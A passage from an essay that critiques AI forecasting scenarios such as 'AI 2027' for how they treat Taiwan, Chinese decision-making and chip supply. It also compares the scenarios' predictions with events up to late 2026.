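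Treating Taiwan as a chip supplier is the best defended of these choices. Any story about compute has to include TSMC's share of American AI chips, and Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI in its two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, published in May 2026. The focus on chips is also convenient, because it is much easier to calculate the effect of losing a factory than to judge what an election in Taipei means to Xi. But it leaves out most of the reasons Beijing has given since 1949 for wanting the island, as well as most of its reasons for waiting.

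Taiwan does almost nothing to affect the outcome in these scenarios. The Taiwanese engineers who wreck their own factory in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* are a rare exception. A commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that forecasters ignore what Taiwan could do. The island had a secret nuclear weapons programme until the United States pressed it to stop in the late 1980s, and it now builds cruise missiles that can reach important targets in China. Another commenter replies that a new nuclear programme would probably cause the war it was meant to prevent, and that Chinese air defences would stop most missiles. A Taiwanese bomb is improbable, but Taiwan's government could change its defence spending, chip exports or terms with Beijing.

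### The writers' defence

*AI 2027* says that much of it is guesswork. The team wrote each period by asking what would happen next, and started again many times until they had a story they found plausible. They then wrote the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The story follows one path among a great many possibilities and is not an estimate of the odds.

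In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says he thinks there are too many possibilities for anyone to predict the course of events, and that forecasters can at best point to broad kinds of outcome. He adds in the subtitle that the date might be 2028.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a missed date as a refutation, but the writers also want readers to take the story as a forecast. Manuel, who posted the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a summary in which the writers call it their "best guess", informed by trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. One appendix is titled "Reminder that this scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation".

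A story can be unlikely even if every step in it is the writer's best guess. If a plot has five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has only a 17 percent chance. Readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. Kokotajlo and colleagues include the restraint of Chinese leaders as one step in their scenario but do not estimate its probability.

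In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says the supporting research turns the scenario from a "cool story" into a serious contribution to debate. He lists five forecasts, which cover compute, timelines, the speed of AI progress after automation, the goals of AI systems, and security. These make the technical plot much easier to check, but none is mainly about whether China would fight over Taiwan, so Taiwan's role in the story depends more on the writers' judgement.

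Wargames might have filled some of that gap. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked Kokotajlo's team to publish the rules of its tabletop exercise and to revise its compute forecast to account for a war in which the United States loses Taiwan's chips. The rules would show whether players could attack Taiwan and what they lost by doing so.

The speed of AI progress could change the Taiwan plot more than any single detail. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything during 2027, but the writers think this could plausibly take up to five times longer. At the slowest pace, Chinese leaders would watch an American lead grow over five years instead of one. That would give them less reason for a preventive war, but it would make an attack on the chip supply more effective.

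### What events have overtaken

Some events in these scenarios did not happen by the dates given. Early 2026 passed without the AI that Scher and Thiergart imagined, which could do almost all remote work, and China had not invaded Taiwan by the start of December 2026. Neither miss is strong evidence against the underlying arguments, since the writers offered those dates as possibilities.

The gap between the two countries' models is about seven months, close to the six that *AI 2027* described for mid-2026. Alexander expected that AI would frighten people with hacking before anything else, and this has also held up well. The break-in at Hugging Face and the Chinese security minister's warning about American hacking models both came in 2026.

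China has not followed the path described in "AI 2027". In that scenario, Beijing has begun to merge its AI companies by mid-2026 and sends more than 80 percent of new chips to one site. In reality, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories still release competing models, and officials spent October 2026 warning against excessive investment. Beijing also kept hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong, whereas in the scenario it smuggles in as many chips as it can.

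The real governments were holding AI talks by autumn 2026, earlier than in the story, where Chinese overtures still lead nowhere in August 2027. The talks were mostly about accidents rather than limits on development.

A delay in AI would also change when the story's events fall relative to elections in Taiwan and the United States. If an automated coder arrives in mid-2028, as Kokotajlo now expects, the plot runs about 15 months late and the August 2027 debate in Beijing moves to around November 2028. Taiwan would have elected a president in January 2028, and Americans would be electing theirs in November. China's leaders would already know whether the Democratic Progressive Party had won a fourth term. *AI 2027* does not need to cover that result because its crucial decisions come before the Taiwanese vote.
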